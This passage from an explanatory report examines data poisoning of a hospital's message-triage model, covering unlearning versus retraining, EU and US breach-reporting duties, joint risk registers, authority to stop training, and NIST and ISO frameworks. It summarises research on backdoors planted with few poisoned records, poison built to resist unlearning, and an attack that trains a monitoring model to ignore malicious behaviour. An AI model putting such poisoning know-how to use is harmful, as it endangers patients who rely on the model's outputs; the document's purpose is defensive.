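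Later work has not reversed this finding. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on classifiers with false labels and with backdoors, and found that their success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method worked with 2,500 false labels but lost accuracy with 5,000. The January 2026 revision of Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper still describes the methods as not yet "ready for prime time". An attacker may also be able to slow unlearning with carefully chosen poison, as *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed.

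These tests assumed that the defender had identified all the poison, which is unlikely after a real intrusion. When the defender finds only part of it, even retraining can fail. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers altered 1% of the training data, and retraining did not remove the harm even when the defender had found and removed 80% of the altered records. Finding 80% of the hospital's 250 poisoned records would leave 50, about the smallest number that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5.

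It also helps to correct false labels instead of deleting the messages. If the hospital deleted 200 of the 250 mislabelled messages about bleeding, 50 of the remaining 200 messages about bleeding would have false labels, or 25%. If it corrected those 200 labels instead, 50 of the 400 would have false labels, or 12.5%.

Unlearning has done better against backdoors triggered by a simple image patch. A method called Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the weights that matter much more for the known poisoned records than for the rest. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed such a backdoor when the defender had found only a tenth of the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original method failed when Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it on subtler poison, so its success may depend on the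 backdoor using a few distinct weights. Retraining costs the hospital 40,000 euros, so it has little reason to risk unlearning instead.

### Legal deadlines for an EU hospital

The hospital's legal deadlines run while the technical investigation continues. The relevant EU rules are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as health care, and the AI Act.

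Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the hospital must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, Article 34 generally requires the hospital to tell the affected patients too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its guidelines that an organisation becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The hospital can therefore briefly investigate a suspicious login before the 72 hours start, but it can't postpone the deadline by failing to investigate. It can send the details in stages, so it can notify the authority before it knows how many models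 the intruder affected.

NIS2 requires a report of any significant incident, including one that could cause considerable harm to other people. Delayed treatment for bleeding patients would probably qualify. Each member state writes the directive into its own law, so the hospital has to check the national rules.

| Deadline in the example | Duty | Does it apply in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 11 November | Early warning under NIS2, within 24 hours | Yes, if the incident is significant |
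| Friday 13 November | Fuller notification under NIS2, within 72 hours | Yes, if the incident is significant |
| Friday 13 November | Report to the data protection authority under the GDPR, within 72 hours | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Without undue delay | Message to affected patients under the GDPR | Yes, if the risk is likely to be high |
| One month after the fuller NIS2 notification | Final report under NIS2 | Yes, if the incident is significant |
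| Within 15 days of learning of a serious incident | Report under the AI Act | Not yet for the hospital's model |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. The hospital built its system and uses it under its own name, so it would have the duties of a provider. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health, normally within 15 days and sooner if someone has died.

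The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postponed the high-risk rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under EU product safety law. The Article 73 duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so it should not affect the hospital before then.

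It is debatable which date applies to the hospital. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes emergency healthcare patient triage, which might cover a model that ranks messages by urgency. If the model counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the later date could apply. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the device makers' trade association MedTech Europe, confirms that medical technology remains under the high-risk rules despite the industry's objections. The hospital would be safer planning for the earlier date. Device law or national patient safety rules may already require any injury to be reported.

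### Must the hospital report records that were altered but not leaked?

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Changing 250 patients' labels is therefore a breach. The hospital must record it internally in any case, but whether it must tell the authority depends on the risk.

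The hospital could reasonably argue that some alterations need not be reported. A risk to patients would be unlikely if it had found the changes within an hour, corrected them before anyone used them, and could show that the intruder had read nothing else. But an account that can edit labels can usually read the messages too, and if the intruder could also edit the logs, the hospital would struggle to prove that nobody had copied the messages.

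In the hospital's case, the labels were also used to train a model that ranked patients. The law refers to a risk to "natural persons", which covers more than the people whose records the intruder changed. It includes a patient who wrote in November and waited a day for an answer, because the breach put her at risk. On that reading, the hospital should report the breach. The opposite view would be hard to defend to a regulator after someone had been injured.

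It is less clear whom the hospital must tell under Article 34. The 250 patients with altered records are the obvious group, but the November patient is not among them, and the GDPR does not make clear whether she counts as affected by the breach. The hospital should tell her anyway, since she may need medical attention. If it contacts only the 250, who have probably already had their answer, it will miss the hundred or so patients whom the model may have put at risk.

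In the US, the breach notification rule under HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, defines a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information in a way the law does not permit, if this compromises the information's security or privacy. The definition doesn't mention alteration, but a hospital would probably still have to report this intrusion because the intruder had access to the messages. The rule presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital must also notify the federal health department by the same deadline.

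### Does the model itself contain personal data?

If the hospital's model contains personal data, a thief who copies its weights causes another breach, and a patient's request for erasure might cover the model. The group would also need a legal reason to keep the withdrawn October model as evidence.

Lawyers have debated for years whether a trained model can itself be personal data. *Hard to Forget* cites a 2018 argument by Veale, Binns and Edwards that models could count as personal data in law. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and told regulators to judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, either directly from the weights or through queries. Regulators must consider all the means that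 the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The hospital's model answers only "urgent" or "routine", so a user who sends it messages will have trouble extracting any text, but someone with the weights has more options. The Board treats resistance to membership inference and to reconstruction of training data as relevant evidence, and the experiments described earlier show that both attacks can succeed.

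Poisoning complicates the assessment because it can make a model leak more of its training data. If the hospital tested its model in September and reasonably concluded that it was anonymous, that conclusion would not cover a model trained on data that an intruder altered after the test. The privacy officer should ask for new tests after any suspected poisoning, and treat the model as personal data until the results arrive. According to the Board's opinion, regulators may also, in some cases, order an organisation to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data. Being able to retrain quickly also helps an organisation cope with such an order.

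### The proposal to relax breach reporting

The EU may soon change the 72-hour rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that organisations report a breach to the authority only if it is likely to cause a high risk, and that they have 96 hours to do so (Taylor Wessing, 2025). This proposal is separate from the Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's deadlines. Legislators split off the AI rules to pass them before August (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

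The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that they kept the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline. They also want each country to have a single entry point for reports under different laws, so an organisation like the hospital might no longer have to report one intrusion through several channels. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. In November 2026, Parliament was still discussing the proposal, and the 72-hour rule still applied.

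The reform would probably make little difference to a hospital whose poisoned model had already sorted patients' messages, because the risk to those patients is high. It would matter more when an organisation finds altered labels before training on them. Under the new threshold, many such cases would never reach a regulator, so regulators would know even less about how often intruders try to change training data.

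## Managing the three risks in one process

After the intrusion at the hospital, the security team could find out which labels had changed, the model team which training runs had used them, and the nurses which patients were still waiting. None of these groups could have protected the patients alone. A joint process sets out in advance how they share this information and who decides what to do with it.

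Organisations commonly keep a risk register, a list of harmful events that could happen, with the likelihood, cost and owner of each. If security, privacy and AI each have their own register, the same intrusion can appear as three unrelated events.

### What separate registers get wrong

A hypothetical company runs a triage model for many hospitals. Each year there is a 4% chance that an intruder gains write access to its training data. Such an intrusion always exposes personal data, and one time in four it also poisons the model. The clean-up costs 1 million euros, the privacy harm 3 million and the poisoning 20 million.

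| Register | Yearly chance | Cost in euros | Expected yearly loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 4% | 1 million | 40,000 |
| Privacy | 4% | 3 million | 120,000 |
| AI | 1% | 20 million | 200,000 |
| Total | | | 360,000 |

The total expected loss is 360,000 euros however the company files the risks, because expected losses add up even when the events are connected. But the company will underestimate the chance of all three harms in the same year if it assumes that the registers describe independent events. It will multiply 4%, 4% and 1% and get 0.0016%, or once in 62,500 years. The true figure is 1%, which is 625 times higher, because poisoning only ever happens after an intrusion that has also exposed personal data.

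On the same assumption, the company would expect at least one of the harms in 8.8% of years, when the true figure is 4%. It would prepare for fairly frequent, separate incidents and neglect the rarer incident that its engineers, lawyers and doctors must handle together.

Separate registers also distort spending. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of an intrusion, $q$ the chance that an intrusion poisons the model, and $C_s$, $C_p$ and $C_m$ the costs of clean-up, privacy harm and poisoning. The expected yearly loss is

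$$p\,(C_s + C_p + q\,C_m)$$

A control that halves $p$ saves 180,000 euros a year, but only 20,000 of that appears in the security register. If the control costs 60,000 a year, a security team that looks only at its own register will reject it, although the company would be 120,000 better off. A control that acts later, such as signing snapshots, is easier to value. If it halves $q$, it saves 100,000 euros, all of it in the AI register. With separate registers, a company will most undervalue the controls that keep intruders out.

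The one-in-four figure is the least certain number here, because there is no public record to estimate it from. But even if no intruder ever poisoned the model, halving intrusions would save 80,000 euros a year, four times the figure in the security register. So the case for counting the losses together doesn't depend on poisoning being common.

### One inventory, and scenarios that cross departments

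The hospital probably already has most of the information it needs for a joint inventory. The security team has a list of systems, the privacy officer has the record of data processing that the GDPR generally requires, and the model team can list the data used in the last training run. The inventory combines these records to show, for each dataset, which accounts can change it, whose data it contains, which models have trained on it and whom those models affect. The people affected are easy to leave out because they may have no record in the dataset, like the patient who first wrote in November.

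In their draft guidance on cybersecurity for AI, Megas and colleagues recommend keeping an inventory of models, access keys, software agents and data, along with their permissions. They warn that it can be hard to tell when purchased software contains AI. Suppose an update to the hospital's labelling tool starts suggesting a label for each message, and busy nurses accept most of the suggestions. The supplier's model now influences the labels in the hospital's training data, but nobody has added it to the inventory.

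A complete inventory would also be a good map for an intruder, so few people should be able to read all of it.

A scenario begins with one event and follows it until it reaches either a control that stops it or a person who comes to harm. The useful result is a list of moments when one team has to tell another something:

- Before the security team closes an incident, it tells the model team whether the intruder's account could write to training data, and since when.
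- When the model team finds a cluster of errors it can't explain, it asks about intrusions before it retrains.
- When the privacy officer sees an unusual number of deletion requests from one kind of patient, both of the other teams hear about it the same day.

In the hospital case, the second of these would have kept the model team from retraining on the intruder's labels.

### A sample register entry

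The hospital could record its own case like this, using the retraining cost and the guess about harm from the earlier decision on whether to retrain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Someone gains unauthorised write access to the message store |
| Assets | Messages, labels, snapshots, urgency model, children's clinic version |
| Ways in | Labelling tool's password, a nurse's computer, an outside contractor, a software package |
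| Security harm | Rebuilding machines and replacing credentials |
| Privacy harm | Exposure of up to 100,000 messages a month; false statements in patients' files |
| Harm from the model | Urgent messages ranked as routine, including those of patients whose records nobody touched |
| Likelihood | Between 1% and 10% a year; the three teams could not agree on a single figure |
| Cost | 40,000 euros to retrain; 500,000 to 2 million if a poisoned model stays in use |
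| Main controls | Two-person label corrections, signed snapshots, monthly recheck of the riskiest messages |
| Trade-off | Old snapshots help to find altered labels but give a thief more messages; delete monthly copies after a year |
| Not known | Whether an odd phrase in messages that nobody reread could act as a trigger |
| Who can stop training | The doctor responsible for patient safety, or a named deputy |
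| Stop when | An unauthorised person may have had write access since the last verified snapshot |
| Next review | After any incident or change of supplier, and at least every six months |

The entry has one owner, but each team fills in the harm it understands. It gives the likelihood as a range because a single figure would imply more precision than the hospital has. The row for what is not known should stay even when it is embarrassing, since a later reader may otherwise assume that the hospital checked and found no problem.

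### Who can stop a training run

One person should be able to stop a training run or a release without first proving that anyone has altered the data. At the hospital, proving it required comparing snapshots and having nurses reread some of the data, and a run that starts in the meantime may produce another poisoned model. The head of the model team is a poor choice for this role if management judges them on whether releases are on time. A doctor responsible for patient safety has less reason to hesitate, but will need the security team's advice on what the intruder could reach.

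According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework, development and deployment should stop safely when severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent. Delaying a training run should require less, only a reasonable suspicion, because a few days' delay usually means that the hospital uses last month's model a little longer. Taking a released model out of use is more disruptive, so the hospital might require stronger evidence unless patients could be in danger.

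Restarting training should be harder than stopping it. The security team would confirm that it has closed the intruder's access, the model team would confirm that it has compared the data, and the privacy officer would confirm that the hospital may lawfully train on what remains. An attacker could abuse this arrangement by setting off false alarms until the model is badly out of date. To limit this risk, the hospital could require the doctor to renew each stop after three working days and give a written reason, which would reveal repeated alarms.

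### Settling trade-offs before an incident

NIST recommends resolving trade-offs transparently and in a way the organisation can justify. Teams can agree on rules for this more easily when nobody is under pressure and no team knows which side of the next dispute it will be on.

Suppose the privacy officer proposes training the hospital's model with differential privacy. In a test, the share of bleeding messages that the model ranks as urgent falls from 98% to 90%. With 400 such messages a month, 32 more patients would wait too long. If the group has already agreed that the model must catch at least 97% of these messages, it rejects the proposal and looks for another way to protect privacy, such as letting fewer people query the model or copy its weights. If the share had fallen only to 97.5%, the group could accept the change and record that two more patients a month would wait too long.

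Other rules might set how long to keep snapshots, when investigators may keep data that a patient has asked the hospital to delete, and how much of a nurse's activity the logs may show. Legal duties set limits that the group can't trade away for money. Each exception also needs an end date, because a temporary one can easily outlast the reason for it. LiteLLM's attacker struck during a week when the team had temporarily widened its release rights.

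### Exercises and supplier terms

A joint exercise tests whether the arrangements work when people are tired and have only part of the information. On a Friday afternoon, with a training run due on Monday, the organiser might tell the hospital's security team that someone has misused the labelling tool's password. The model team gets only a complaint from a nurse, and the privacy officer gets only a call from a worried patient. The organiser then measures how long staff take to stop the run, and how long they take to start looking for patients whose messages the model has already sorted.

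The second time is probably more revealing, because no security tool raises an alarm for it. The organiser should vary the scenario and not announce the date, because NIST warns that people can game measurements, and a team will do well on a script it has rehearsed.

Megas and colleagues recommend including suppliers of models or data in plans for AI incidents and coordinating with them to detect data poisoning. They also suggest requiring vendors to disclose what data a model covers and what help they will give after an incident.

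A confidentiality clause usually requires a supplier to report data theft. The hospital also needs to hear when someone could have changed data, even if the supplier has found no sign that they did. The contract could require the supplier, within a day or two, to name the affected deliveries and the dates of possible access. After the Mercor breach, such a notice would have shown customers which deliveries to compare with older copies. The duty should continue after the contract ends, because the hospital may still be training on data it bought two years earlier.

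NIST points out that the two sides may also measure risk differently. A labelling company that promises 99% correct labels could keep its promise while mislabelling every message about bleeding, since those make up only 0.4% of the hospital's data. The contract should therefore set a separate standard for each dangerous kind of message.

### What the frameworks cover

Several published frameworks could support such a process, and NIST's are free and voluntary. Its AI framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists 106 outcomes, such as knowing which suppliers matter most. The Privacy Framework 1.1 has a similar structure but covers problems that data processing causes people. The draft Cyber AI Profile applies the cybersecurity outcomes to AI.

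Outside auditors can certify an organisation against three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC): ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. The standards describe how to run a management system, with policies, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers.

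| Framework | How it deals with poisoning |
|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Names it as a common security concern and refers to the Cybersecurity Framework |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Covers it through general outcomes on protecting the integrity of data |
| NIST Privacy Framework 1.1 (draft) | Covers it as a loss of integrity that can cause people problems |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Names it in four places in the part on governance, all about AI used for cyber defence |
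| ISO/IEC 42001 | Names it in its guidance as a security threat specific to AI; also has controls on data quality and provenance |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Covers it through general controls on access, changes and suppliers |
| ISO/IEC 27701 | Covers it only where the altered records are personal data |

NIST recommends managing AI risks along with cybersecurity and privacy risks, which it says will "yield a more integrated outcome and organizational efficiencies". The chapter gives no procedure for doing so and no evidence of the benefit. It does suggest giving more attention early on to systems trained on sensitive data and to those whose output affects people. This advice suits the hospital, whose model fits both descriptions.

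The draft Cyber AI Profile is the most specific about training data. It has separate columns for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. One of its examples of poisoning involves a model that monitors a network and keeps learning from the data it collects. An attacker can set off harmless alarms until the model learns to ignore the behaviour that caused them, then use the same behaviour in a real attack. For a hospital's triage model, the relevant column is the one on securing AI systems. In the governance part of that column, Megas and colleagues say that the origin of data should count as much as the origin of software and hardware, though they don't use the word "poisoning" there.

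The draft also ranks each outcome by urgency, using three ranks. For securing AI systems, it gives the highest rank to managing supply chain risk as part of the organisation's wider risk management. It gives the lowest to deciding who is accountable, understanding privacy obligations and including cybersecurity in the organisation's wider risk management. The draft stresses that the lowest rank, "foundational", does not mean unimportant. Still, a hospital with little money that started with the highest-ranked outcomes would get to much of the joint process last.

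Someone looking for help with poisoning may be sent from one NIST document to another without finding complete guidance. NIST's AI framework refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for security problems, but the draft that applies that framework to AI covers only cybersecurity. A hospital could cover the whole event by combining the documents, but it would have to work out the connections itself. None of them explains how to trace an incident from an altered label, through the models that learned from it, to the patient who waited too long. The attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) describes both poisoning and privacy attacks, but it doesn't cover how to divide the work of managing them.

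The three ISO standards share a common structure, so an organisation can assess risks, run audits and hold management reviews for all three at once. The standards don't require this, so a company could hold all three certificates and still keep three risk registers that nobody compares.

### Frameworks under revision

Several of these documents are likely to change. NIST (2025) planned a fuller draft of the Cyber AI Profile for 2026 and promised that the final version would show how it corresponds to the AI framework, which would help close the gap. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists governance challenges and the need for consistent AI terms among the main themes of a January workshop on the draft.

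NIST has since changed its terms again, and the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "super intelligence" where the draft uses "artificial intelligence". NIST held three more working sessions in April and May 2026. The page lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" and offers only the December 2025 draft, under its old name. A hospital can use the draft for ideas but shouldn't write its reference numbers into a contract.

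NIST (2026) also said the final Privacy Framework 1.1, realigned with the Cybersecurity Framework, would be released that year. Biometric Update's *NIST updates privacy framework to better align with new cybersecurity framework* (2025) quotes NIST's Julie Chua as saying organisations can use the two together to manage the full range of privacy and cybersecurity risks. According to JD Supra's *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI* (2025), NIST recommends adding the AI framework.

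NIST is revising the AI framework. The web edition of *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) notes that a White House plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction doesn't mention security, but the revision could still affect it. The current text advises organisations to consider how harm may differ between groups of people, and an attack on one kind of patient is easiest to notice when the hospital reports results for each group. Weakening that advice would therefore be a loss for security. NIST's main *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces a planned profile for critical infrastructure, which may be more useful to hospitals than the general text.

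### Proposals for governments

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies will not invest enough in the integrity of AI on their own, and propose four ways the US government could help. The first is to organise attacks on AI developers with the developers' consent. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into their infrastructure, and private security companies would try to poison the most advanced models.

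Such exercises could measure how often careful poisoning attempts go unnoticed, which can't be learned from the public record. If developers missed nine out of ten planted attacks, the lack of confirmed cases would be far less reassuring. The results would need careful handling, because a report on which attacks went undetected would also help real attackers. Developers may also hesitate to give access to agencies whose work involves breaking into software.

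Banerjee and Aarne also want NIST to write voluntary security frameworks with concrete technical guidance for protecting AI throughout its development. The Cyber AI Profile partly does this, but it lists outcomes and considerations more than technical steps. Megas and colleagues say NIST is also preparing sets of detailed security controls for particular uses of AI, including the fine-tuning of predictive models. Those may be closer to what Banerjee and Aarne want and to what the hospital needs.

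The third proposal is a centre, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and national security agencies would exchange information about threats. It could collect reports of failed attacks, which companies seldom publish and breach laws may not require them to report. Companies might share little if they feared lawsuits or regulators, so the centre's value would depend on how it protected the information they gave it. The last proposal is for new government research programmes, including ones on securing AI infrastructure and on detecting models that serve an attacker.

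All four proposals are for developers of the most advanced models. Banerjee and Aarne leave out smaller systems to avoid unnecessary costs. A hospital would benefit indirectly if the model it started from became safer, but the proposals would not help with its own labels, and it could not join the proposed centre as described. The argument for government support is also based on national security, which is a weaker reason to protect a triage model than a model that writes software for the armed forces.

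### Would a joint process dilute expertise?

Merging the three teams into one could easily make risk management worse. A privacy lawyer knows when a breach must be reported to the regulator, and an incident responder knows how to copy a machine's memory before rebuilding it. Few people can do both well. A merged team also tends to take on the priorities of whoever leads it. If that is the head of security, objections to keeping another year of patients' messages might never reach senior management.

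EU law also gives reason for caution if the hospital's privacy officer is its data protection officer under the GDPR. The hospital must not tell a data protection officer how to do that job or assign them other duties that create a conflict of interest. Someone who decides how the hospital trains its model, for example, would struggle to check that decision independently.

The three teams can run a joint process without merging. They keep their own staff and managers, and share the inventory, the register and the exercises. If three people meet for two hours every month, the hospital spends 72 working hours a year on meetings alone, which is less than two weeks of one person's work.

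The objection is weaker for a small clinic, where one person may already look after computers, privacy and buying software. NIST acknowledges that smaller organisations may face different challenges. The clinic has no separate teams to lose, but it may need outside experts to help with an incident and should know in advance whom to call.

### What a single score hides

The invented company's total of 360,000 euros is useful for comparing budgets, but it can obscure who bears the losses. Suppose the company kept its old snapshots for longer. Investigators could then find altered labels sooner, which would cut the cost of a poisoning from 20 million euros to 12 million. But a thief would get more messages, so the privacy harm would rise from 3 million euros to 4 million.

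| Expected yearly loss in euros | Now | With longer storage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Privacy | 120,000 | 160,000 |
| Poisoning | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 360,000 | 320,000 |

The total drops by 40,000 euros, but the expected privacy loss rises by a third, and part of that loss falls on people who wrote to a hospital years ago and gain nothing from a better model today. A manager who sees only the total will approve the change. It might still be right, but the people who approve it should have to look at all three lines, and the privacy officer should be able to send the decision to senior management if the privacy line rises by more than an agreed amount.

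NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic, which is a good reason not to average scores across characteristics. A model that is very secure but inaccurate on emergencies is still dangerous. The joint register should list the financial loss, the number of people affected and the worst credible outcome separately, with the total used only for spending decisions.

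### When a certificate stands in for security

A customer seldom has the time to examine a supplier's systems and may accept a certificate instead. In March 2026, TechCrunch reported on an anonymous post about Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain compliance certificates. The post alleged that Delve had supplied customers with fabricated evidence and relied on auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied the allegations, saying that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the compliance reports and that it offers customers templates, as its competitors do.

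LiteLLM had used Delve for two security certifications, and dropped the firm soon after attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM's software in March. The allegations don't prove that LiteLLM's own certificates were false. A stricter audit might not have prevented the attack, since the attackers apparently used credentials stolen through another organisation's tool.

A genuine certificate has limits too. An auditor checks a sample of evidence from a limited period, within a scope that the company chooses. A labelling company could have its office systems and customer portal certified but leave out the platform where its workers enter labels. The hospital would then learn nothing from the certificate about the labels it buys.

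The hospital can still ask for certificates, because preparing for a real audit makes a supplier write down who has access to what. It should also read each certificate's stated scope and ask a few questions that paperwork alone can't answer, such as when the supplier last restored an old delivery and compared it with the signed original. A supplier that has done this can send the result the same day.

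### Does joint management reduce losses?

No published study appears to compare losses in organisations that manage these risks together with losses in organisations that manage them separately. NIST's claim about better outcomes and the argument from the three registers are reasonable expectations, but neither is a measured result. There is also little evidence on how organisations divide the work. Surveys by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, have found that many heads of privacy are now also responsible for AI governance, but this doesn't establish whether they hear about an intrusion before the next training run.

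A study of whether a joint process reduces losses would have to be very large. If a joint process cut the yearly chance of an intrusion from 4% to 2%, researchers would need to follow about 1,100 organisations with a joint process and 1,100 without one for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. To detect a fall in the yearly chance of poisoning from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 in each group, even if every victim noticed the poisoning. The comparison could also mislead, because organisations that choose a joint process may already have more money and better security.

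Exercises can provide weaker evidence much sooner. The hospital could run one before it introduces the joint process and a different one of similar difficulty six months later, then compare how long staff took to stop the training run and to begin looking for patients. A fall from two days to three hours would mean that nurses could start rereading the November messages almost two days earlier in an attack like the one in October, but it would not prove that the hospital will lose less money.
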